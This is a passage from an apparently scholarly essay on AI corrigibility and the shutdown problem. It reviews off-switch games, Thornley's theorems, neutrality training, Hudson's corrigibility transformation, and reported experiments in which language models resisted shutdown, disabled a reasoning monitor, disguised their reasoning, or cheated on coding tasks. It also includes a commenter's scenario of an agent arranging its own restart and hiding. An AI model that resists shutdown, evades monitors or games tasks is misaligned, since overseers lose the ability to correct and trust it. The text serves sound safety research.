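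A programming error can have the same effect as a bad prior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the human's values take one of two equally likely forms, and the agent's reward formula has a 10% chance of containing a plus sign where it should have a minus. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In 5% of cases, the agent has the bug and the human has the values for which it matters. The agent then expects to gain 54 points from a plan that actually loses the human 50. It ignores an order to shut down, since nothing the human says can make the plan look bad. These cases reduce the human's expected score by 2.5 points, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

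Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey shutdown orders, and the human again ends up better off. But when the game also lets the agent avoid the place where the human can give the order, the faulty agent does so. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people need the button most when other safeguards have failed, and the agent's beliefs about what people want are one of those safeguards.

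*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down properly if certain conditions hold. Among other things, the human must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better, and the agent must know what the human has observed. The programmers in the drug case might meet the first condition, at least if the drugs are bad enough. The second is harder to guarantee, because they may have found out about the drugs in a way the agent doesn't know about.

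### When the human is perfectly rational

So far, every failure has needed a fallible human or an agent with something wrong in its beliefs or its code. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that neither is necessary, because it's enough for each side to know something the other doesn't.

In their example, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

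| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. If the human has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The overall average is 1. Now suppose the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when it has written new-style code. Running the old-style code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant waits, the human can infer that the code is new-style, and she approves it only if she has version 2.0, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75. The assistant bypasses her half the time under the best policy, even though she never makes a mistake and it wants exactly what she wants.

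Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it defer less. The problem goes away if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, because always waiting is then one of the best policies.

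So in the drug case, an agent with a good prior might still bypass competent programmers if it has seen trial results that it can't fully pass on. The original game left this out by giving the human all the relevant information.

It also left out some doubts about how the agent reasons. Rob asks because a choice made with more information is, on average, at least as good. Neth points out that this holds only for agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Some reasonable-looking agents don't meet both conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. And real machines will have to approximate updating, because doing it exactly takes too much computation, so a sensible machine should not be certain that it will update correctly.

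### Is a refusal always a failure?

Defenders of assistance games have a good answer to at least part of this: they say the failure comes from a bad prior, not from the updating. If the prior gives some weight to what people really want and the agent learns well, then by the time it refuses to shut down, it does so because shutting down really would be worse for people. It could still be wrong about that, but a more capable agent should make fewer such mistakes.

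This is right about the third row of the table. If the hotel is worth 30 to Alice, Rob does her no harm by booking it without asking. But it doesn't help with the fourth row, because the agent's prior determines what it can learn. An agent that is sure people want drugs will read their protests as evidence about which drug they want, and greater intelligence won't fix that. Arbital adds that if anybody knew how to write a prior that reliably led to people's real values, they could build the agent and let it act on its own. The answer therefore replaces the problem of making an agent defer with the problem of writing a prior that makes deference unnecessary.

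A bolder defence denies that a well-built agent's refusal is a failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off-switch. Adults also give orders they would regret, and an assistant that really understood them might be right to ignore some of those orders.

Whether that is a defence depends on what the concern was. The Rob who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 can expect 40 from booking at once. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, asking her and then obeying is worth slightly less, 39.7. If Rob can ask and then do as he likes, he will book the hotel even when she says no. After a no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, which would then be worth 45 on average, and an 84% chance that she wouldn't, in which case it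 would be worth −5 on average. Booking is therefore still worth nearly 3 points.

Rob meets the concern that Alice should end up in good hotels, provided that his prior is sensible, but not the concern that she should be able to stop him. Neth gives another, higher-stakes example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is confident enough might reason about this plan exactly as Rob does about the hotel, and nobody could stop it.

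The purpose written down for the drug case was to be able to stop an agent that has the wrong goal. A well-built agent with a true picture of people's values doesn't have the wrong goal, so that purpose doesn't cover its refusals. The bolder defence may be correct, but it addresses a different worry. Someone who had written "machines shouldn't drug people" as the purpose could reasonably accept it. But even they might hesitate because, as Garber and colleagues note, the payoff an agent maximises may not capture everything people want.

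On the control reading, the off-switch game passes the replay only if the prior leaves room for serious harm, the programmers are fairly reliable, and the agent has no better source than them and no important knowledge it can't share. If any of these conditions fails, the drugging can go ahead. This still improves on the 2015 agent, and it might be worth having for an early system that knows little and that people watch closely.

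One can also read an assistance game more modestly, as an exact statement of what people want from a machine rather than a method for building one. Critics who read it this way will compare it with other statements of the problem and won't count the failed replay against it, since a statement of a problem doesn't have to prevent anything. But people do build these agents. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving assistance games, which helped people in the video game Minecraft, where they could have had any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. A prior over those goals is enormous but still much easier to write than one over everything people care about.

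### When clearer instructions stop the resistance

With real systems, it's just as easy to change the failure case without noticing. In the shutdown experiment with the maths problems, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials, varying how clearly they told thirteen models to allow a shutdown. Thorstad reports that a plain instruction in the user's message cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted its task, and to 2% when it was told that this took priority over literally any other instruction.

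The instruction's placement mattered as well as its wording. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. In the worst case, a model interfered with the shutdown 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

A 2025 follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, tried similar changes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. Without any instruction about shutdown, the model went along with it immediately in 7% of runs. With a warning that it might have to shut down and should comply, this rose to 84%. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came before everything else, it was 100%, and it stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that they would wipe it and replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time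 with the clear instructions, in 500 runs each. (The 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs, because the researchers counted any delay as a failure to comply.)

Whether the clearer instructions fixed the failure or changed the case depends on how the case is defined. If the case is a model that resists shutdown even though its operator has plainly put shutdown first, the clearer instructions leave the case intact. The failure then disappeared in DeepMind's runs but persisted at 2% in Schlatter's runs with Grok 4. If the case is instead a model that resists because whoever wrote its instructions didn't foresee a conflict between the task and the shutdown, clear instructions change the case, because whoever wrote them did foresee it. The model itself is the same, and under the old instructions it would presumably behave as it did before.

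The drug case is of this second kind. The programmers wrongly thought it was enough to tell the agent they were dissatisfied. A fix for them would have to change the agent and leave the vague instructions alone.

Google DeepMind instead asked whether the models resisted out of something like a survival drive. Changing the instructions was a sensible way to test this, since a strong survival drive should persist when the wording changes. The researchers also kept to the spirit of the replay by using the original instructions but removing the conflict, so that the shutdown came after the model had finished its maths. All three models then complied every time. The researchers concluded that the experiment is weak evidence of a survival drive, and they didn't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

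Newer models resist shutdown less often in the *ShutdownMod* tests (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), but they still sometimes do. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

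The check removes a good excuse for resisting a request, that it might be fake. In separate runs without the check, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of cases on the harder benchmark, compared with none when it could check. Doubt can be reasonable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorised requests that researchers hid in the data it was reading. But doubt doesn't explain all the resistance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine.

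## Second test: what new costs does the reply bring?

The reservoir engineers could prevent every flood by keeping the reservoir empty, but then the village would have no water. A reply to an impossibility result can have the same kind of drawback, so even when it prevents the original failure, one has to work out what is lost in doing so.

It helps to keep a ledger with five entries:

- Lost performance: how much worse the new agent does its ordinary work.
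- Added assumptions: what has to be true now that didn't have to be true before.
- Harder training: the extra data, computing time or skill that it takes to build the agent.
- New failure modes: harm that the old agent wouldn't have caused.
- Narrower scope: situations that the original concern covers and the reply doesn't.

Each entry should give the size of the cost and when it arises. Lost performance should be recorded in the original units, even if the reply introduces a new measure of success.

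A cost shows that a reply has changed the subject when the reply gives up the property that made the problem hard. Suppose engineers have to make a reservoir above a village safe. If they keep the water a metre below its old level, the village loses part of its supply, but they have still solved the problem. If they empty the reservoir, they have changed the subject, since the problem was hard only because people wanted to store water above the village. One can often find the property that made a problem hard by looking at what the impossibility proof uses.

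### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can affect its own shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with a certain probability, say 50%. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability, or try to cause one, which raises it. These efforts change nothing else. The agent meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
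- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next in each situation.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers better odds of getting the first instead of the second.

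An agent like this will reliably try to prevent a button press if it would rather keep running, or to cause one if it would rather shut down, because tampering makes the outcome it prefers more likely.

The remaining possibility is an agent with no preference about shutdown. The second theorem keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is exactly indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it.

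Thornley's example is an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so there are at most 6 ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. Ties are rarer when there are more possible outcomes, so with 0 to 100 facts the agent would have a preference in at least 99% of pairs. Under these conditions, an agent has a motive to touch the button unless the run that stops and the run that continues are exactly equally good to it.

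The third theorem shows that agents will give up points to tamper. Suppose an agent would give up 1 point today to gain 3 tomorrow, so that it prefers scores of 5 and then 7 to 6 and then 4. If it likes 6 and then 4 at least as much as 6 and then shutdown, it must also prefer 5 and then 7 to 6 and then shutdown. It will therefore give up a point today to be running tomorrow. If it instead prefers 6 and then shutdown to 6 and then 4, a mirror-image argument shows that it will give up points to be shut down. The more patient the agent, the more points it will give up.

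The trouble with shutdown comes from two properties of the agent: discrimination, meaning that it has many preferences, and patience, meaning that it cares about the future. A useful agent needs both, so a reply that gets an agent to accept shutdown by removing either one also removes something the agent needs to be useful. Nayebi's reply comes close to removing patience, since its many-round agent must care very little about the future.

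### Dropping completeness

Thornley looks for a condition that a useful agent could violate. An agent that didn't think one step ahead would be useless. Training agents to dislike tampering is more promising, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, so completeness is the remaining candidate.

Someone deciding whether to become a vet or a pilot may have no preference, and may still have none if pilots earn an extra £500 a year. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to either option. An agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences.

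Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose agents with enormous gaps in one particular place. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths, however good one of them is. They call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The fact-finding agent would keep its ranking of the short runs and its ranking of the long runs, but would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. (Critics dispute whether such gaps would last.)

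Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down might therefore be expected to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley and colleagues answer that an agent in the wider world can't choose when shutdown comes, but can only change the odds of it coming early or late. They expect an agent that satisfies POST to be neutral about those odds, meaning that it won't sacrifice anything to shift them, because doing so would be like freely agreeing to toss a coin and then paying to bias it.

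Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the approach to neural networks and language models. An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a test question about drafting a mayor's speech, which shows what neutrality involves. The model can leave its shutdown odds alone or spend some effort on changing them:

| | Score if shutdown comes early | Score if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Average score |
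|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score changes the odds, while a neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and leaves the odds unchanged.

This protection works even if the agent has a bad goal. In the drug case, a neutral agent would still want to drug people, but it wouldn't use any resources to avoid shutdown.

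The step from random choice to neutrality needs extra assumptions. An agent with no preference between two prospects has to dislike giving something up to move probability between them. Resisting shutdown also has to involve a sacrifice, meaning that for every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is better for the agent at some length and no worse at any other. An agent might change the administrator's password to speed up its own work and happen to lock out the people who would shut it down. The agent gives up nothing by making this change, so neutrality doesn't forbid it. Thornley and colleagues find their argument plausible but call it "somewhat speculative".

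### Two scores and a reward

The experiments use coins as a stand-in for whatever the agent is supposed to achieve, and score agents in two ways. For each possible length *l*, let Pr(*l*) be the probability that the agent's run has that length, C(*l*) the average number of coins it collects in runs of that length, and M(*l*) the highest average any agent could achieve at that length.

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × C(*l*) / M(*l*)

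Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*)

When there are two lengths to choose from, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

In training, the agent goes through the same small world many times in a row. It can't remember its earlier runs or tell one run from another. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

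λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect at this length. If the agent had used all lengths equally often, *N* would equal (*i* − 1)/*k*. The reward therefore shrinks when the agent has overused a length and grows when it has neglected one.

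In a series of two runs, with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects every available coin gets a reward of 1 for the first run. For the second, it gets about 0.949 if the run has the same length as the first and 1.054 if it doesn't. Always choosing the longer length gives a total of 1.949. Alternating would give more, but the agent doesn't know which run it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random. With even odds, that gives 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, an agent that maximises this reward gets the maximum score for both Usefulness and Neutrality.

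Dividing by *m* gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward, no matter how much more the long run is worth to the user.

### The experiments

Thornley and colleagues started with very simple agents that used lookup tables instead of neural networks. In the main example, a run lasts 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 4 more. After 131,072 runs, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time. Agents learned to collect coins well in about as many runs with the new reward as with the ordinary one.

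Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids that weren't used in training. The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports fine-tuning two language models on multiple-choice questions about tasks with a short and a long option.

| System | Neutrality: ordinary | Neutrality: new reward | Usefulness: ordinary | Usefulness: new reward |
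|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

(For the two language models, "ordinary" means before fine-tuning.)

The neural networks did better on Usefulness with the new reward, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on but lost more when the grids changed. The researchers suspect that choosing at random stops an agent from fitting its training grids too closely.

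The new reward divides by *m*, the most an agent could achieve. Nobody knows *m* outside a grid, but a rough estimate may be good enough. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division and changed the value of one coin, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as that coin was worth between one-tenth and ten times as much as the other.

The language models then answered 500 questions they hadn't trained on, similar to the one about the mayor's speech. After training, Qwen's average probability of paying to change the shutdown odds fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to about 0% for Llama. The trained models will almost never pay if developers always use the most likely answer, but if developers sample from the probabilities, as is common, Qwen will still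 pay 30% of the time.

Llama also overgeneralized from its training. It became reluctant to change the odds even when doing so would have raised its score at both lengths, though neutrality doesn't require that reluctance. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep itself running. Training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

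### Nine coins or five

Thorstad objects that these scores hide a high safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 9 in a long run, and can get the long run by pressing a button. An agent that always presses the button collects 9 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 5 on average. But both agents have a Usefulness of 1, since the first scores 9/9 and the second scores 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 9/9.

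If the long run offers *R* coins, the neutral agent gets (1 + *R*)/2 coins on average, which is 1/2 + 1/(2*R*) of what the other agent gets.

| Coins in the long run | Always extends | Neutral | Neutral agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 99 | 99 | 50 | 50.5% |

The share falls towards one half, while the number of lost coins grows without limit. Adding more lengths makes the loss worse. If there are ten lengths and only the longest is worth much, a fully neutral agent would get about a tenth.

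Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he shouldn't pay because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. His mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best at each length but ignores that it could choose the better length.

The tax can be estimated from Cullen and colleagues' first language-model experiment. On 1,000 test questions, a model with the ordinary reward always took the best long option. The model with the new reward took it 436 times and the best short option 564 times. Both scored 1.000 for Usefulness. Given how the researchers drew the coin values, the long option was worth about 48 coins on average and the short one about 40. So the model with the new reward would have collected about 43.5 coins per question, 9% less than the model with the ordinary reward.

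Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose not to simply count coins because an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer long runs and so might resist shutdown.

Their main answer is that the agent chooses randomly only in training. In the wider world, they expect a neutral agent to act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its shutdown odds, and otherwise to do as well as it can. Suppose early and late shutdown are equally likely. One plan yields 1 coin if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and another yields 2 if early and 3 if late. The agent chooses the first plan because it averages 5 coins rather than 2.5, so it can still make long-term investments.

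This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will dither, but the agent can still lose more than half of what it could have had. Suppose the long run has a 10% chance of happening, and the agent could raise that to 90% by spending a tenth of a coin. Paying would be worth 8.1 coins on average, and not paying is worth 1.8. The neutral agent doesn't pay, so on average it gets 22% of what it would get by paying.

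Whether this counts as a cost depends on why the run is likely to be short. If people have decided to switch the agent off, they want it to forgo the extra coins. But the run may be short only because a robot's battery is low and the charger is across the room. Neutrality would apply there too, since the researchers suggest training agents with options such as asking for more time or spending resources to stay operational. Nobody wanted the robot to stop, so this loss does count as a cost. People can reduce it by plugging the robot in themselves or by setting longer default run times.

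The agent still discriminates between options of the same length, and it is still patient, but it loses its willingness to extend its own life. For most jobs that is a small loss. For an undersea probe that has to keep itself running for a year, it removes almost all of the agent's usefulness. Nobody has yet measured how many coins these agents collect in new environments when the count ignores length, though Cullen and colleagues plan to. Thorstad would still want evidence that agents are likely to resist shutdown when it matters before accepting even a moderate loss of usefulness.

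### A reply that claims to cost nothing

Hudson proposes a "corrigibility transformation" that turns nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, "without sacrificing performance". Shutdown counts as a kind of update. The construction has four parts:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates that costs it nothing.
2. Score each action by how well the original goal would expect things to go if the agent took that action and refused any update.
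3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. Have the agent choose the action with the highest score now, without regard to its later scores.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. The robot can first make a detour, costing 1 point, to a button that disables the tile. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

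| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusals, it disables the tile. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. The agent looks only one action ahead, but the score for each action already includes a prediction about the long run, so the agent isn't impatient in the relevant sense.

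Hudson proves that the transformed agent can earn as much as the original agent would up to the first update request. The proof assumes that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on its goal. The original agent is an easy benchmark to match, though, because it planned to refuse any request. Suppose there is 1 coin nearby and 9 coins further off, with no time to fetch both, and a 95% chance that people will shut the agent down before it gets to the 9. The transformed agent goes for the 9 coins and collects 0.45 on average, when it could have taken the nearby coin and had 1. This happens because Hudson's definition of corrigibility makes the agent choose as if updates never took effect.

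According to Cullen and colleagues, a neutral agent would do better here because it would take the 95% as given and pick up the nearby coin. Hudson objects that such agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. If so, they would go for the 9 coins too. Who is right depends on whether the agents learn to weigh each length by its real odds, and the published tests don't settle that.

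The transformed agent does better with the low battery. Losing power isn't an update, so the robot goes to the charger as it would have under its original goal. But the same feature narrows the reply's scope, because the agent accepts only updates that arrive through designated channels. In one of Hudson's grid experiments, the agent is meant to accept shutdown from a designated tile and disable another tile that isn't designated. If the programmers in the drug case found the official channel broken and tried to unplug the agent, it would have its old reason to stop them.

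Neutrality has the opposite gap, since it covers shutdown by any route but not a change of goal. Rewriting an agent's goal may not change how long it runs, so the agent can still prefer to keep its current goal, and it may give something up to prevent the change.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it showed an intent to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated around 90% of the time, about as often as before, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. That fits the theory, since the transformation isn't supposed to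 improve a bad goal or make the agent worse at pursuing it. But giving models the goal in a prompt is a much weaker test than training them on it.

The two ledgers look like this:

| | Same-length preferences | Corrigibility transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | The agent won't pay to extend its own run | The agent ignores the chance that people will stop it |
| Added assumptions | Resisting shutdown always costs the agent something | Blocking the update channel always costs the agent something, and outcomes don't depend on its goal |
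| Harder training | Many runs in the same world (32 or 64 in the experiments) | A second part of the model that learns to predict long-run results |
| New failure modes | Reluctance to extend a run even when that is better at every length | A free way to refuse updates |
| Narrower scope | Shutdown only | Designated channels only |

Hudson names further drawbacks. An agent can do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or accidentally block updates as a side effect of its actions. An extension of the method covers agents that the first agent builds, but someone has to know in advance which actions would create agents that don't accept correction. Whoever controls the update channel could also use a good agent for their own ends.

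The option to refuse without penalty is the riskiest entry in the table. The original shutdown problem arises because training may not give an agent the goal its designers intended. If training fails here and the agent keeps its original goal, its designers will have given it an easier way to resist shutdown.

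## Third test: do critics accept the new problem as the old one?

The reservoir engineers can check their own proof, but the third test is to ask the villagers, who complained about the flooding, whether they accept the new problem as the old one. They don't have to accept the solution. A villager whose house flooded in the driftwood storm might agree that a gauge no storm could jam would protect her, but doubt that anyone can build one. She would still be accepting the new problem. Or she might admire the engineers' controller but say that it has nothing to do with her house, in which case she would be rejecting the new problem.

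Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, gave a split answer of this kind when he accepted Thornley's restatement of the shutdown problem but treated the solution as still open. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), an early version of Thornley's paper won $16,000, the largest prize among 118 entries. Soares, one of the judges, praised it for breaking the problem into finer assumptions and arguing about which of them could be weakened. But he also wanted much more on what happens to an agent that violates the standard axioms of rational preference, and called the entry "a great start".

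To apply the test:

1. Find the critic's own statement of the concern, preferably one written before the reply.
2. Ask what result would change the critic's mind.
3. See whether both sides can write down one question whose answer they would both accept.

Critics rarely answer the second question unprompted, but their comments on other work can provide an answer. Maximilian Snyder won another prize in the contest for a small impossibility result about shutdown. Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposals, because one can ask which of its two conditions a proposal gives up and why.

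One condition is that if two actions are equally likely to lead to shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score. The other is that if one action does better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it. Without this second condition, the agent might pay to change its odds of shutdown. Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions, and these numbers show how the conflict arises:

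| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| X | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Y | 10% | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Z | 90% | 4 | 8 | 4.4 |

W is better than X whether or not shutdown happens, and Y is better than Z in the same way. X and Y are equally likely to lead to shutdown, so the agent prefers X for its higher average, and it prefers Z to W for the same reason. Its preferences are therefore circular: W over X, X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over W. Thornley's neutral agents keep the second condition, so they must sometimes break the first, and someone with Soares's standards would want to know when.

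### Petersen's choice rule

Soares had doubts about incomplete preferences before Thornley entered the contest. After reading Thornley's entry, John Wentworth and David Lorell developed those doubts in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences will tend to fill them, by committing itself in advance or modifying itself, because otherwise it misses out on gains.

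Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. Someone offers to swap its A+ for B, and then to swap B for A. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proposes a rule that prevents this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It rejects any plan it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it finds exactly as good as a rejected one. It can follow any remaining plan, but it can't later switch to one that was worse than another at the start. An agent that has swapped A+ for B will therefore keep B.

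Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never settles for a plan when it knew of a better one, even if chance events affect the outcome. He explains that Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed an agent that looks just one step ahead and gives up what it has only for something it prefers.

But the rule might still fill the gaps if each choice rules out some later ones, until the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and defines it as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

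Petersen argues that trammelling can't happen if the agent knows what choices might lie ahead. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could have picked either at the start, so its options haven't shrunk.

Trammelling can happen if the agent discovers options it had never thought of. Suppose it turns down A+ and takes a path that it believes leads only to B, then finds that the path also offers A. Taking A would leave it with something worse than the A+ it turned down, so an extended version of the rule makes it take B, even though it has no preference between A and B.

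Petersen proves a limit on this. If the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups, then at least as many options as there are groups will remain open to it, however many choices it faces. Thornley's fact-finding agent would therefore still have both the best short run and the best long run open to it. The proof leaves out chance events, and Petersen says that the argument about the mule is conceptual rather than formal.

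### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth replied in the comments on Petersen's article that, for shutdown, what matters is what the agent does, not what the rule would have let it do. Suppose an agent can choose at the start between a plan in which someone presses its button and one in which nobody does. It picks the second plan and from then on stops anyone from pressing the button. The fact that it could have picked the first plan doesn't help the people trying to press it. In Wentworth's view, the argument about the mule "seems to redefine trammelling as a different thing", because all the trammelling now happens when the agent picks its plan.

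Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't show a complete preference, since an agent offered A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow. He cared about permissible options because Thornley's proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind whether its chances shift towards early or late shutdown, and an agent that counts both among its best options doesn't mind. He agreed that not minding isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that the other parts of the proposal are also needed.

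Petersen is right about what a single choice shows. But the programmers in the drug case have one agent and need to stop it today, so Wentworth's measure fits their purpose better.

### A tree with A, B and A+

Another commenter made the objection more concrete with a small decision tree. The agent chooses between A and B, and if it chooses B, it can then trade B for A+. As before, it prefers A+ to A and can't compare B with either.

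| Plan | Result | Does Petersen's rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | A | No, because A+ is available and better |
| Take B and keep it | B | Yes |
| Take B and trade it for A+ | A+ | Yes |

Both permitted plans start with B. The agent has no preference between A and B, but it will choose B every time.

Let A be a future in which the agent keeps running, B one in which someone presses the button, and A+ one in which the agent runs under better conditions. The agent will always start by getting its button pressed. The commenter imagined an agent that arranges to restart itself later, then goes quiet to avoid detection.

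Petersen replied that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. The reply is right about the results, but the commenter was asking about the first move. If an agent arranges its own shutdown and may also arrange to undo it, people don't control the button at either point.

### The question they came to share

The discussion improved when Wentworth noticed that he and Petersen were using "preferences" in different senses. Petersen meant the preferences that a designer feeds into the choice rule. Wentworth meant revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Wentworth cared about whether the revealed preferences of a capable agent following Petersen's rule would still have a gap.

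Petersen objected that behaviour rarely settles what someone prefers, since a person who takes A instead of B may just be indifferent. Wentworth answered that solving the shutdown problem requires unusually informative behaviour. The agent must spend resources to improve its results both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, but never to change whether it is pressed. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, it can't be indifferent both between A and B and between A+ and B, so only a gap in its preferences fits the behaviour.

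Petersen accepted this as roughly right. He had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and Thornley's other principles, so he couldn't give a definite answer to Wentworth's question. But he took his results as grounds for optimism.

Wentworth then published *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), which describes a case that can be used to test the rule. A commenter on the post gave a numerical example. Suppose 100 runs would produce 10 cases of A+, 40 of A and 50 of B if the agent left the button alone. The agent could instead cause a press in 30 runs that would have ended in A, and prevent a press in 30 runs that would have ended in B, turning the latter into A+. The totals would then be 40 cases of A+, 10 of A and still 50 of B.

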